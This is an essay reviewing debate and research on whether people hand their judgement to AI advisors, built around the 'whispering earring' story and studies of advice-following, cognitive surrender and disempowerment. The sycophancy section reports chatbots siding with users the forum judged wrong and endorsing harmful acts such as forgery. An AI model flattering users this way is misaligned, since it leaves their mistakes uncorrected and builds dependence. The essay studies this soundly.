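Such power can affect behaviour even when nobody uses it. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the republican idea to AI, points out that a slave will probably act as his master wishes because he expects the master to step in otherwise. An employee whose manager sees a list of every time she overrides the company's AI may start to defer to it for a similar reason.

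Niko Kolodny, the philosopher Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, gives the earring's defenders some support. He thinks being ranked below somebody is worse than merely being in their power, and that only individual human beings can be ranked this way. On his view, no one can be the inferior of an earring or a company. A person could still be the inferior of the company's owners, if she and the owners both recognise that the owners have power over her.

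### The first whisper

Everyone who wore the earring for life ignored its first whisper, the advice to take it off. Yet the histories include no wearer who disobeyed the earring without regretting it. These rich and much-loved people should therefore have regretted keeping it on, but the story includes no such regret. One of the first readers, pktechgirl, wrote, "I don't see how you can accept everything but the first command."

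*Contra The Usual Interpretation* treats the earring's whispered warning as part of informed consent. In this reading, the earring serves its wearers but knows that many of them would regard what follows as death, so it warns them once and then does as they wish. A manipulative device could have lied. The author admits that this falls well short of modern medical standards, and suspects that the earring might not warn someone who was happy to have their thinking moved elsewhere.

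The whisper doesn't explain any risks, though. If a surgeon said only "Better for you if you refuse this operation", and then operated when the patient shrugged, the patient would not be informed. The earring also "always tells you what will make you happiest". If this includes the whisper, the wearer would be happier without the earring, whatever she believes about personal identity. Kadmi Rachumion, the sage in the story, found that every wearer had heard the whisper, so the essay's argument works only if all of them would have objected to the process. The essay suggests that the story takes one culture's view of the self for granted, which would explain why they would all object, but the story gives no direct evidence about what the wearers believed.

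The whisper may have been right on the first day and wrong later. A woman who takes the earring off in the first week loses very little. After twenty years her own judgement may be so weak that she is better off keeping it on, which would explain why the earring never repeats the suggestion. She could then regret her first decision to keep the earring on without regretting any later advice she followed, just as someone might regret moving abroad at twenty but be right to stay there at forty for her children's sake. Both statements in the histories would be true, and the earring would have been honest throughout. But its good advice would also have kept her, step by step, in a situation she should never have got into.

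The essay concedes that a darker explanation is possible: the wearers could not express their regret. Once the clicks control how a wearer pronounces each letter, anything she says about the earring comes from the earring. But there is only one earring, and Kadmi spoke to several living wearers, so at least some had presumably taken it off and could speak for themselves.

Alexander may also have forgotten the earring's first whisper when he wrote the sentence about regret. Even so, anyone who defends wearing the earring because it is always right has to explain why that advice was wrong.

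### Survival, freedom and correction

Arguments about the earring tend to treat three questions as one: whether the wearer survives as the same person, whether she is free, and whether anyone could correct the earring if it went wrong. These cases show that the answers can differ.

| Case | Does the person survive? | Is she free, in Pettit's sense? | Could anyone correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
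| Someone taking stimulants for ADHD | Yes | Yes, if nobody can make her take them | Yes, she can judge them when they wear off |
| A patient in a coma | Yes | No, she cannot choose at all | Yes, her family can call in another doctor |
| Someone whose jewel has replaced her brain | Yes, if continuity is enough | Yes, if nobody has power over the jewel | Hard, because the brain is no longer there for comparison |
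| Someone who has worn the earring for twenty years | Disputed | Only if nobody could use it to mislead her | Probably not by her |

Suppose the defenders are right about survival and freedom: the wearer is the same person, the earring has no will of its own, and nobody can tamper with it. The earring may still have a fault. Say it learned her tastes when she was thirty and healthy, fails to detect that she has since developed diabetes, and keeps recommending honey cakes for breakfast. Nobody intended this, and Pettit holds that only the control of another agent makes a choice properly unfree. She can therefore be entirely free and still the same person while following advice that makes her ill.

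If she had kept her own judgement, she might connect the cakes with feeling tired, but the earring now does that sort of thinking for her. The essay's view of survival makes this problem harder to solve, because if her mind has moved into the earring, the mind that would have to notice the fault is the one that has it.

Defenders can reply that brains also go wrong without their owners noticing, and nobody calls that a loss of control to AI. This is true, but a woman with a failing memory usually has relatives and doctors whose memories work. Brains also tend to fail one at a time, whereas a fault in a popular advisor could affect millions of people at once, including the relatives and doctors.

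To correct an advisor, someone has to notice the mistake and someone has to be able to change the advisor or stop using it. The right to refuse only allows people to stop using it. The ferry company's directors might notice that the AI's timetable was bad for the islanders and still be unable to afford to reject it. Raz's requirement that an authority be knowable comes closest to addressing this, but it concerns recognising a good authority and provides no way to repair a bad one.

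Someone other than the wearer can make the correction. In the story, the priests and Kadmi uncover the problem, which is possible because there is only one earring and the rest of the city doesn't wear it. A company can sell the same chatbot to everyone in a city, including the people who might otherwise have noticed the problem from outside.

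## The view that real advisors leave people in charge

Some critics reject the story's premises, which the earring's defenders accept. They point out that chatbots are good at some things and poor at others, that many of them flatter people instead of advising them well, that anyone can switch to another chatbot, and that laws and office procedures leave important decisions to people. On this view, most of life is unlike the case of the dealer who does best by letting an AI judge every engine.

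### No advisor is better at everything

Computers have played better chess than people for decades, and they are now ahead of nearly everyone in mathematics. In July 2025 an AI from Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), language models could solve important open problems by the summer of 2026. "Better" has a clear meaning in mathematics because mathematicians can check a proof.

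Forecasting is closer to advice, since anyone who recommends a course of action is predicting how it will turn out. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that compares AI to electricity and rejects the idea that superintelligence is coming soon. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that much of what happens is random and that good forecasters already make few avoidable mistakes. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter of the same name, they add that a huge amount of calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting.

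AI forecasters have since caught up with the best individuals. In July 2026 an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that they had matched superforecasters, the people with the best records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The win surprised even the forecasters, who earlier in the summer had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten.

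These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says the recent tournaments were more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that a team of professionals had beaten a team of bots in every comparison up to then.

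Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and the evidence on this is mixed. The chatbot that promoted the worse fund did not clearly outdo financial professionals. AI raised more for charity than trained canvassers did, but giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

The forecasting contests also leave out the questions that matter most for advice, which ask what will happen if a person does one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, and would not guess whether it was ahead of the average smart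 person.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice. Suppose people who move to the coast usually become happier, but only because most of them have just retired with plenty of money. The forecast that people who move will become happier is then correct, even though moving isn't what makes them happier.

There is no agreed way to score many personal decisions. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took fifty requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. People used to giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, compared two popular human replies to each request with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing who wrote them. They ranked the AI replies higher, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit.

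But they were judging how good the advice looked, and nobody had to follow it. In a British trial that tracked people afterward, personal advice from a chatbot brought no lasting gain in well-being. Kumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on everything except avoiding flattery, so a model that scores higher on benchmarks may give worse advice. Companies have since replaced both models with stronger ones, so these results don't set a limit on what AI advisors can do.

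An advisor that is good on average may still be unreliable. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The dealer would want this information too, because an advisor that is right about 90% of engines is much less useful if it sometimes changes its verdict when she asks again.

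These are good reasons not to defer to one advisor on everything, but they don't help people in fields where the advisor really is better. Few users are superforecasters, so an AI that only equals superforecasters is still far better at forecasting than most people who might consult it. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. An AI is also faster and cheaper to consult than a human team. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast and got it in five minutes, and he thinks a team would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

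Where there is no agreed score, nobody can show that the advice beats the baseline, so the argument gives no reason to defer. Alexander relied on this himself in the Astral Codex Ten article about superforecasters. He describes asking two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause in which his own movement has invested heavily. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. He decided that the question was too different from those on which the AIs had proved accurate, and kept hoping. He also admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

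His reason for overriding them was fair, but people can give it for almost any important decision, and they will seldom find out whether they were right to override. People who defer on such questions will also seldom find out whether they were right.

### Many chatbots flatter their users

The earring tells its wearer what is best for her even when she would rather hear something else. Many chatbots, by contrast, tend to tell people they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this is and how it affects people.

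The researchers first tested 11 models from seven developers. On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time. The paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

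Three experiments then compared people who got a flattering reply with people who got a critical one. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the flattering reply changed their answers, relative to the critical one.

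| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with a supposedly human or AI author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. They often called the flattering models objective or fair. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which had the same title, covered only the first and third of these experiments, with 1,604 people. In the second, which they added for publication in *Science*, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

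The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as agreement. So part of the difference may come from the critical reply making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. The experiments also measured people's intentions after one conversation, and mostly didn't track what they went on to do. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, are no longer current, and newer ones may flatter more or less.

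If chatbots flatter people, they fail the argument's first premise, since agreeing with somebody who is wrong doesn't beat her baseline. A flattered user also seems to stay in charge. If she changes her mind about a quarrel, the chatbot changes its verdict too, so her own opinion settles the matter.

But she can become dependent on a flatterer without making better decisions. She returns because she likes hearing that she was right, and each visit makes her more confident. The earring weakens its wearer's judgement because the wearer stops using it. With a flattering chatbot, she still uses her judgement, but her mistakes go uncorrected, especially if she consults the chatbot instead of a friend who would have told her to apologise. Her growing trust could also make her easier to steer. If an advisor has agreed with her about nine quarrels, she may be more willing to buy the bank's expensive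 fund when it recommends it, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

Developers can try to remove the flattery, but they have a commercial reason not to try hard. Raters in the study by Kumar and colleagues found GPT-5 slightly less eager to please than GPT-4o, and many users publicly asked for GPT-4o back when OpenAI launched GPT-5. If developers do succeed, they will remove one of the main differences between a chatbot and the earring. So although flattery is a good reason to doubt that people today are in the wearer's position, it gives little reason to expect that they never will be.

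### People can compare advisors, switch or stop

The earring's wearer can't get a second opinion from another earring, because Til Iosophrang has only one, but a person with a phone can put the same question to several chatbots. For example, Alexander asked two rival AI forecasters how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was between 5 and 10%. A comparison like this takes little time or money, and might well expose an advisor with an unusual fault or a hidden commission.

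As with Armstrong's oracles, though, the comparison proves little if the advisors are too alike. Astral Codex Ten explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software around it. Two competing firms may therefore be using the same model, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The three forecasts about colds agree closely, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right.

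Suppose a man who has behaved badly towards his brother asks two chatbots about it, and each takes the user's side in 51% of such cases. If their errors are independent, both will take his side about 26% of the time, so he has a good chance of hearing some criticism. If they flatter people in exactly the same cases, both will take his side 51% of the time, and the second opinion adds nothing. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in models from all seven developers, but they report how often each model flatters people, not how often the models do so in the same cases.

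Using different models does help some forecasters. Hindustan Times reports that some of the best systems get models from different companies to investigate parts of a question and debate the answer. But forecasters learn from the results which combinations work, whereas the man with the brother has to choose between two opinions about himself. If he picks the one he likes better, he will probably pick the flattering one, so competition between advisors may reward flattery as easily as honesty.

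Switching advisors also limits a vendor's power more than it reduces the user's dependence. A firm that changes its accountants every year is fairly safe from any one of them, but its directors may still not understand the accounts. A dealer who has lost her skill at judging engines doesn't regain it by replacing one advisor with another. To regain it, she has to judge at least some cars without an advisor.

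An advisor can hardly take control of people who never consult it, and many people don't consult the best advisor they have. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide in AI as Normal Technology that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Alexander complains that smart people on Twitter keep repeating things that an AI could have told them were false.

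However, the use of thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 introduced a switch that decided automatically when to use one. Most users had probably not reconsidered which model gave better answers, since OpenAI now chose for them. People may resist a better advisor for a long time and then start using it because a company changed the default.

### Law and procedure keep decisions with people

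Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that a long series of steps separates the two. This argument doesn't depend on chatbots staying mediocre. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank presentation based on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Developers build a language model, companies turn it into a code editor, and individuals start making simple apps with it. Finally, society adapts, perhaps to software that is different for each person. This last stage can require new rules or reorganised workplaces and may take decades; air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology.

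Each step lets people decide what AI may do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, and should be, so that it can't remove them by becoming more capable. Medicine is one of their examples. Most American doctors said in a 2024 survey that they used AI, but this included software that transcribed their notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. Doctors may use chatbots more now, but malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation still give them strong reasons not to let ChatGPT treat their patients.

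They have since qualified this position without giving it up. In the guide, published in September 2025, they accept that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan's "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?", published in May 2026, separates two arguments that readers had tended to merge, one about jobs and one about misuse. Slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs, but it doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Against misuse, they recommend spreading defences across society instead of relying on emergency restrictions on AI companies.

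The same distinction applies to advice, although they don't make this point. A hospital that wants to use an AI advisor must satisfy its lawyers, insurers and committees, while a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband needs nobody's approval. Slow procedures therefore protect institutions better than individuals, although institutions face more pressure from competitors to speed those procedures up.

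Even in a hospital, procedure mainly protects formal authority. A doctor who signs whatever diagnosis the AI suggests has followed the rules and will be responsible if the patient sues, but she has given up effective control. A stricter rule could require her to record her reasons, but she could copy those from the AI too.

Liability might even encourage her to defer. Courts often judge a doctor by comparing her with what competent doctors normally do. Relying on AI diagnosis is legally risky while it is unproven. But if it becomes standard practice and is usually right, a doctor who overrides it and makes a mistake will find her decision harder to defend than one who followed it and made a mistake. The law would still hold her responsible, but it would discourage her from using her own judgement. Courts may not rule this way, and legislators could protect doctors who override an AI for good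 reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that institutions are free to write better rules. They call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", so they don't claim that people will stay in charge no matter what they do. But a reviewer in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, takes the essay to imply that new AI safety laws would be premature because they would aim at the wrong problems. If so, people would have to rely mostly on existing rules, which legislators and professional bodies wrote to prevent careless work. They probably never considered an advisor so accurate that taking care would seem pointless.

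### What would count against each side

In the superforecasters article, Astral Codex Ten expects to have a good idea within a year, and a decisive answer within two, of whether AI forecasters will stay near the level of the best people or far surpass them. If they level off, Narayanan and Kapoor will have good evidence of a natural limit in at least one field. If they become much better than the best teams, including on conditional questions, it will be much harder to argue that advisors are better than people only at games and mathematics.

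The two sides should agree on the test beforehand, though. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives a 60% chance that AI will meaningfully outperform most trained forecasters by the end of November 2026. Beating superforecasters who work without AI would be enough to fulfill this prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams that are allowed to use simple automated tools, so both could come true.

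To test who has effective control, researchers would have to change the advice. They could give doctors simulated cases, ask for a first opinion, and then show them an AI's suggestion, which is sometimes deliberately wrong. If the final diagnoses follow the wrong suggestions almost as often as the right ones, the doctors are not in charge, even though they sign the diagnoses. If the doctors reject most of the wrong suggestions and accept most of the right ones, they are still in control, even if they agree with the AI in nearly every ordinary case.

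Researchers would need to follow heavy users who stop using a chatbot or switch to another to find out whether people can really leave. If those who stop soon decide as well as they did before they had an advisor, the earring is a poor comparison. If they do much worse for a long time, or go straight to another chatbot and follow it just as closely, their freedom to leave protects them from a particular company but not from dependence. A steady movement of customers from flattering chatbots to more critical ones would also suggest that people can correct for flattery themselves, although Cheng and colleagues' results would lead one to expect the opposite.

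## Whether people follow AI advice and stop checking it

Psychologists have run experiments in which they secretly change an AI's advice, though with puzzles and film trivia instead of diagnoses. Other researchers have asked people, weeks after they got advice from a chatbot, what they did about it, and some have used AI to sort through more than a million real conversations. These studies bear on whether people stop overriding an advisor and just follow its advice.

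### What people did after one conversation

The British trial that found no lasting gain in well-being also measured how often people acted on the advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Each participant picked a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and then chatted with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem of their own and the rest to talk about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% came back and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

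Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how readily people try any harmless suggestion, or say they did.

People with very serious problems followed the advice less often, but 62% of them still said they had followed it. The researchers had an AI rate how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each piece of advice was, but these ratings made no clear difference to whether people followed it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to what is at stake. That may be true, but the trial can't establish it, because people brought their own problems and got different advice. A careful person would follow a chatbot's advice to see a doctor about chest pains more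 often than a tip about jogging.

The chatbot could see the answers that half of the people who discussed a problem had given to the researchers' questionnaire. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but it may be larger in ordinary use, because a chatbot with a memory could learn much more from hundreds of conversations than from a questionnaire.

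People can also follow advice without deferring to it. They may decide for themselves that asking for a raise makes sense, or truthfully say they followed advice to ring a sister they were going to ring anyway. Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't only recommending what they had already planned. The trial had no group that got the same advice from a friend, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than they follow each other.

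The well-being result makes it harder to explain the high figures as sensible deference. Participants chose their topics before the random assignment, so people in the hobby group presumably had similar problems and dealt with them without the chatbot's help. Those who discussed a problem with the chatbot felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, and a few weeks later the two groups felt equally well. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. It may be that people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

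So most people followed advice that, by this measure, did not beat the baseline. Two or three weeks is a short time to judge a career change, though, and participants had only one conversation with the AI. They used a model from May 2024 and were told to treat its advice with caution, and a filter removed replies it judged harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

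### Secretly changing the advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) looked for cognitive surrender in three experiments with 1,372 people by making some of a chatbot's answers wrong. Participants typed their questions to the chatbot on a survey page, although some websites wrongly describe the paper as a test of AI earpieces.

Everyone tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People could consult or ignore the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with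 a short, confident explanation.

The first experiment was a laboratory study of 359 people. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answers were right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when its answers were wrong, about 14 points less (the paper's summary gives 15).

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The table shows how often they then gave its answer as their own.

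| Experiment and conditions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In four of the five rows, people followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice, so they can't have checked much of it. With only 30 seconds, they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, although that difference could easily be chance.

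In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice twice as often as the others and accepted right advice slightly more often, but they still followed most of the wrong answers they asked for. So people can check a chatbot when they have a reason to. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, we can't tell how much each contributed. The feedback may have mattered more, since it made it easy to learn that the chatbot was often wrong.

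But the right-hand column exaggerates how far people deferred. Even without a chatbot, people got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. A man who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents and reads "10 cents" from the chatbot has followed bad advice, but the advice hasn't changed his answer. The 14-point fall in accuracy across all the puzzles with wrong advice is a better measure. If the chatbot affected people only when they consulted it, it turned about 27 right answers into wrong ones in every 100 consultations, which is still a lot for puzzles that anyone can check with a pencil.

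Shaw and Nave's chatbot made exactly the errors that people were already inclined to make, so its agreement was much weaker evidence that they were right than agreement from the car dealer's AI, whose errors were independent of hers. But people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who got more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

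The chatbot was wrong about half of the time, but people who had it still solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. Using it was therefore reasonable for someone with no better information. The advantage disappeared with the bonus and feedback. People then solved 63% of the puzzles when they had the chatbot and 64% of the puzzles they had to do alone. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Their experiments show people following good and bad advice too uniformly, rather than following advice too often.

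People also differed a lot in how much they relied on the chatbot. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted it once or never, and their scores didn't depend on whether it was right. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to make mistakes when using it, while those who did better on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to.

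These were seven puzzles in one sitting, so they can't show whether someone who uses the same advisor every day learns to distrust it after a few bad experiences or stops checking its advice after many good ones.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person with an AI advisor can accept its answer, go with her own, or admit that she doesn't know and wait or ask somebody else. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects the third option in five experiments with 3,132 people.

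The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in writing and a fairly weak AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all the questions wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments therefore show what people do when a plausible but wrong answer is available, not how good AI advice usually is.

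In the first experiment, people who had no AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult one declined 6%. In the second, which fixed a technical fault, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last three experiments also compared people with and without money at stake. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

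| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, advice appeared unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, advice appeared unasked | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

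Under the payment rule, a typical participant in the third experiment would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 38 cents with it. When people had the AI, having money at stake made them ask for advice slightly less often and answer correctly more often. One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the figures are clear. Even with money at stake, people with the AI still used the option to decline far less often than normal.

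The AI also made people much more confident. In the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence, people with nothing at stake rated theirs at about 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who gains 10 cents for a right answer and loses 10 cents for a wrong one should answer whenever she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. With money at stake, people who had the AI were about 74% confident on average, so most of them had good reason to answer, given what they believed. Their confidence was misplaced, but anyone who had used a recent chatbot had some grounds for expecting it to know about a famous film, and nothing in the experiment warned them otherwise.

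The loss of correct answers is harder to excuse. Without money at stake, people got about 28% of the questions right on their own and 9% with the AI. Even a vague memory of a football shirt was a better guide than the AI's advice, so some people must have given up a correct answer that they remembered, or would have worked out, for one that the AI had made up.

The results hardly changed when the advice appeared without being requested. This matters because search engines and writing tools increasingly show people AI suggestions they never asked for. The earring also whispers whenever it has something to recommend, so its wearer doesn't first decide that she wants advice, as someone who had to ask for it would.

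### Conversations outside the laboratory

Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment. Their study comes closer than experiments can to showing how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary life.

They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which exists when a conversation gives the AI an opportunity to distort what the user believes, values or does. Disempowerment is actualised if the distortion happens. For example, a patient who depends on one doctor for both her prescriptions and her understanding of her illness is potentially disempowered, but if the doctor acts in her interests, the disempowerment is never actualised.

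Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for borrowed value judgements or for misdirected actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Because these figures are separate, the share of conversations with at least one severe type may be somewhat higher than 0.076%. The figures also average over all uses of Claude, and rates differed by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of the total, and in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

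Some of the flagged conversations closely resemble the story. According to the software's summaries, some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Others consulted Claude on almost everything before doing it, including whether to shower or eat first.

The researchers found actualised false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actualised misdirected actions in 0.018%. They could detect these only when the user wrote something that revealed them, such as regret at sending a message Claude had drafted. Most people who regret a message don't tell the chatbot, so the true rates are probably higher.

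Raters using this test would mark the earring's wearers as severe potential, because the wearers hand over decisions in every part of their lives. But the raters would find little to mark as actualised, because no wearer ever regretted following the advice. Anyone who thinks the wearers have lost something will see this as a flaw in the method, though the earring's defenders could reply that the result is correct.

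Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They couldn't explain the rise. It came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual. A shift towards personal topics can't be the whole cause, because the share also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. Or, as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may have complained about failed code, leaving emotional conversations as a larger share of the ratings.

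Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those where they had visibly come to believe something false. They did so much less often than average where there were signs that they had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. This may be because people notice when a message they sent ruins a friendship, but a false belief feels true to the person who holds it. Approval is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is still checking the advice.

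Many developers train chatbots partly on such approval, using a preference model that predicts which of several replies people would like best. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They invented 360 conversations in which a user invites the AI to take over, for example by asking it what to do. Claude wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model scored them. Picking replies with higher scores neither increased how often the chosen reply took the decision away from the user nor reduced it much.

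All of these numbers depend on AI raters. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. People who use other chatbots may behave differently. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect whether someone gradually asked for more help over time.

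### Asking a chatbot to decide

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how the wording of people's requests to chatbots changes over time. Here an oracle is an authority on personal questions, rather than a sealed machine like Armstrong's. A user who asks "Should I quit my job?" treats the chatbot as an oracle, but if she asks what to consider before quitting, she keeps the decision for herself. The paper makes the same distinction between asking what a friend meant and asking what he might have meant, and between having a chatbot write a personal message and having it edit one.

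In 68,000 public requests from 2023 to 2026, the oracle type became more common, and younger people used it more. The trend was similar in 140,000 requests that 52 volunteers donated from their chat histories. The volunteers underestimated how often they made oracle requests. When they saw the results, many were surprised and unhappy, and said they intended to make fewer.

This is the most direct evidence that people can drift into relying on a chatbot without noticing. But people who ask a chatbot what to do don't always follow its answer. A woman who asks whether to quit may read the answer, disagree and stay. Her reaction may show her what she wanted, as disappointment at a coin toss can. The volunteers may also have been unusually interested in their own habits.

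How a chatbot behaves also seems to matter. Across 95,000 requests from 1,015 participants in a longer study, people whose chatbot was biased towards taking a particular side asked more oracle questions. Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 520 people. Those who saw AI as warmer and had a higher opinion of it tended to use it more as an oracle.

People don't accept all AI advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in Britain and the United States about their values and then built three AI advisors for each of them. The first recommended what the person's values favoured, for reasons that appealed to those values. The second made the same recommendation for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite. For example, it might tell a devoted father to take a promotion because the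 money would help him care for his children.

When participants chose which advisor they would rather ask about everyday dilemmas, the third advisor was the most popular, with 40% of the choices. This suggests that people don't simply want to hear that they are right, at least when they can compare advisors side by side. But this preference could make people easier to steer, since a clever salesman would also appeal to a customer's values while recommending something else.

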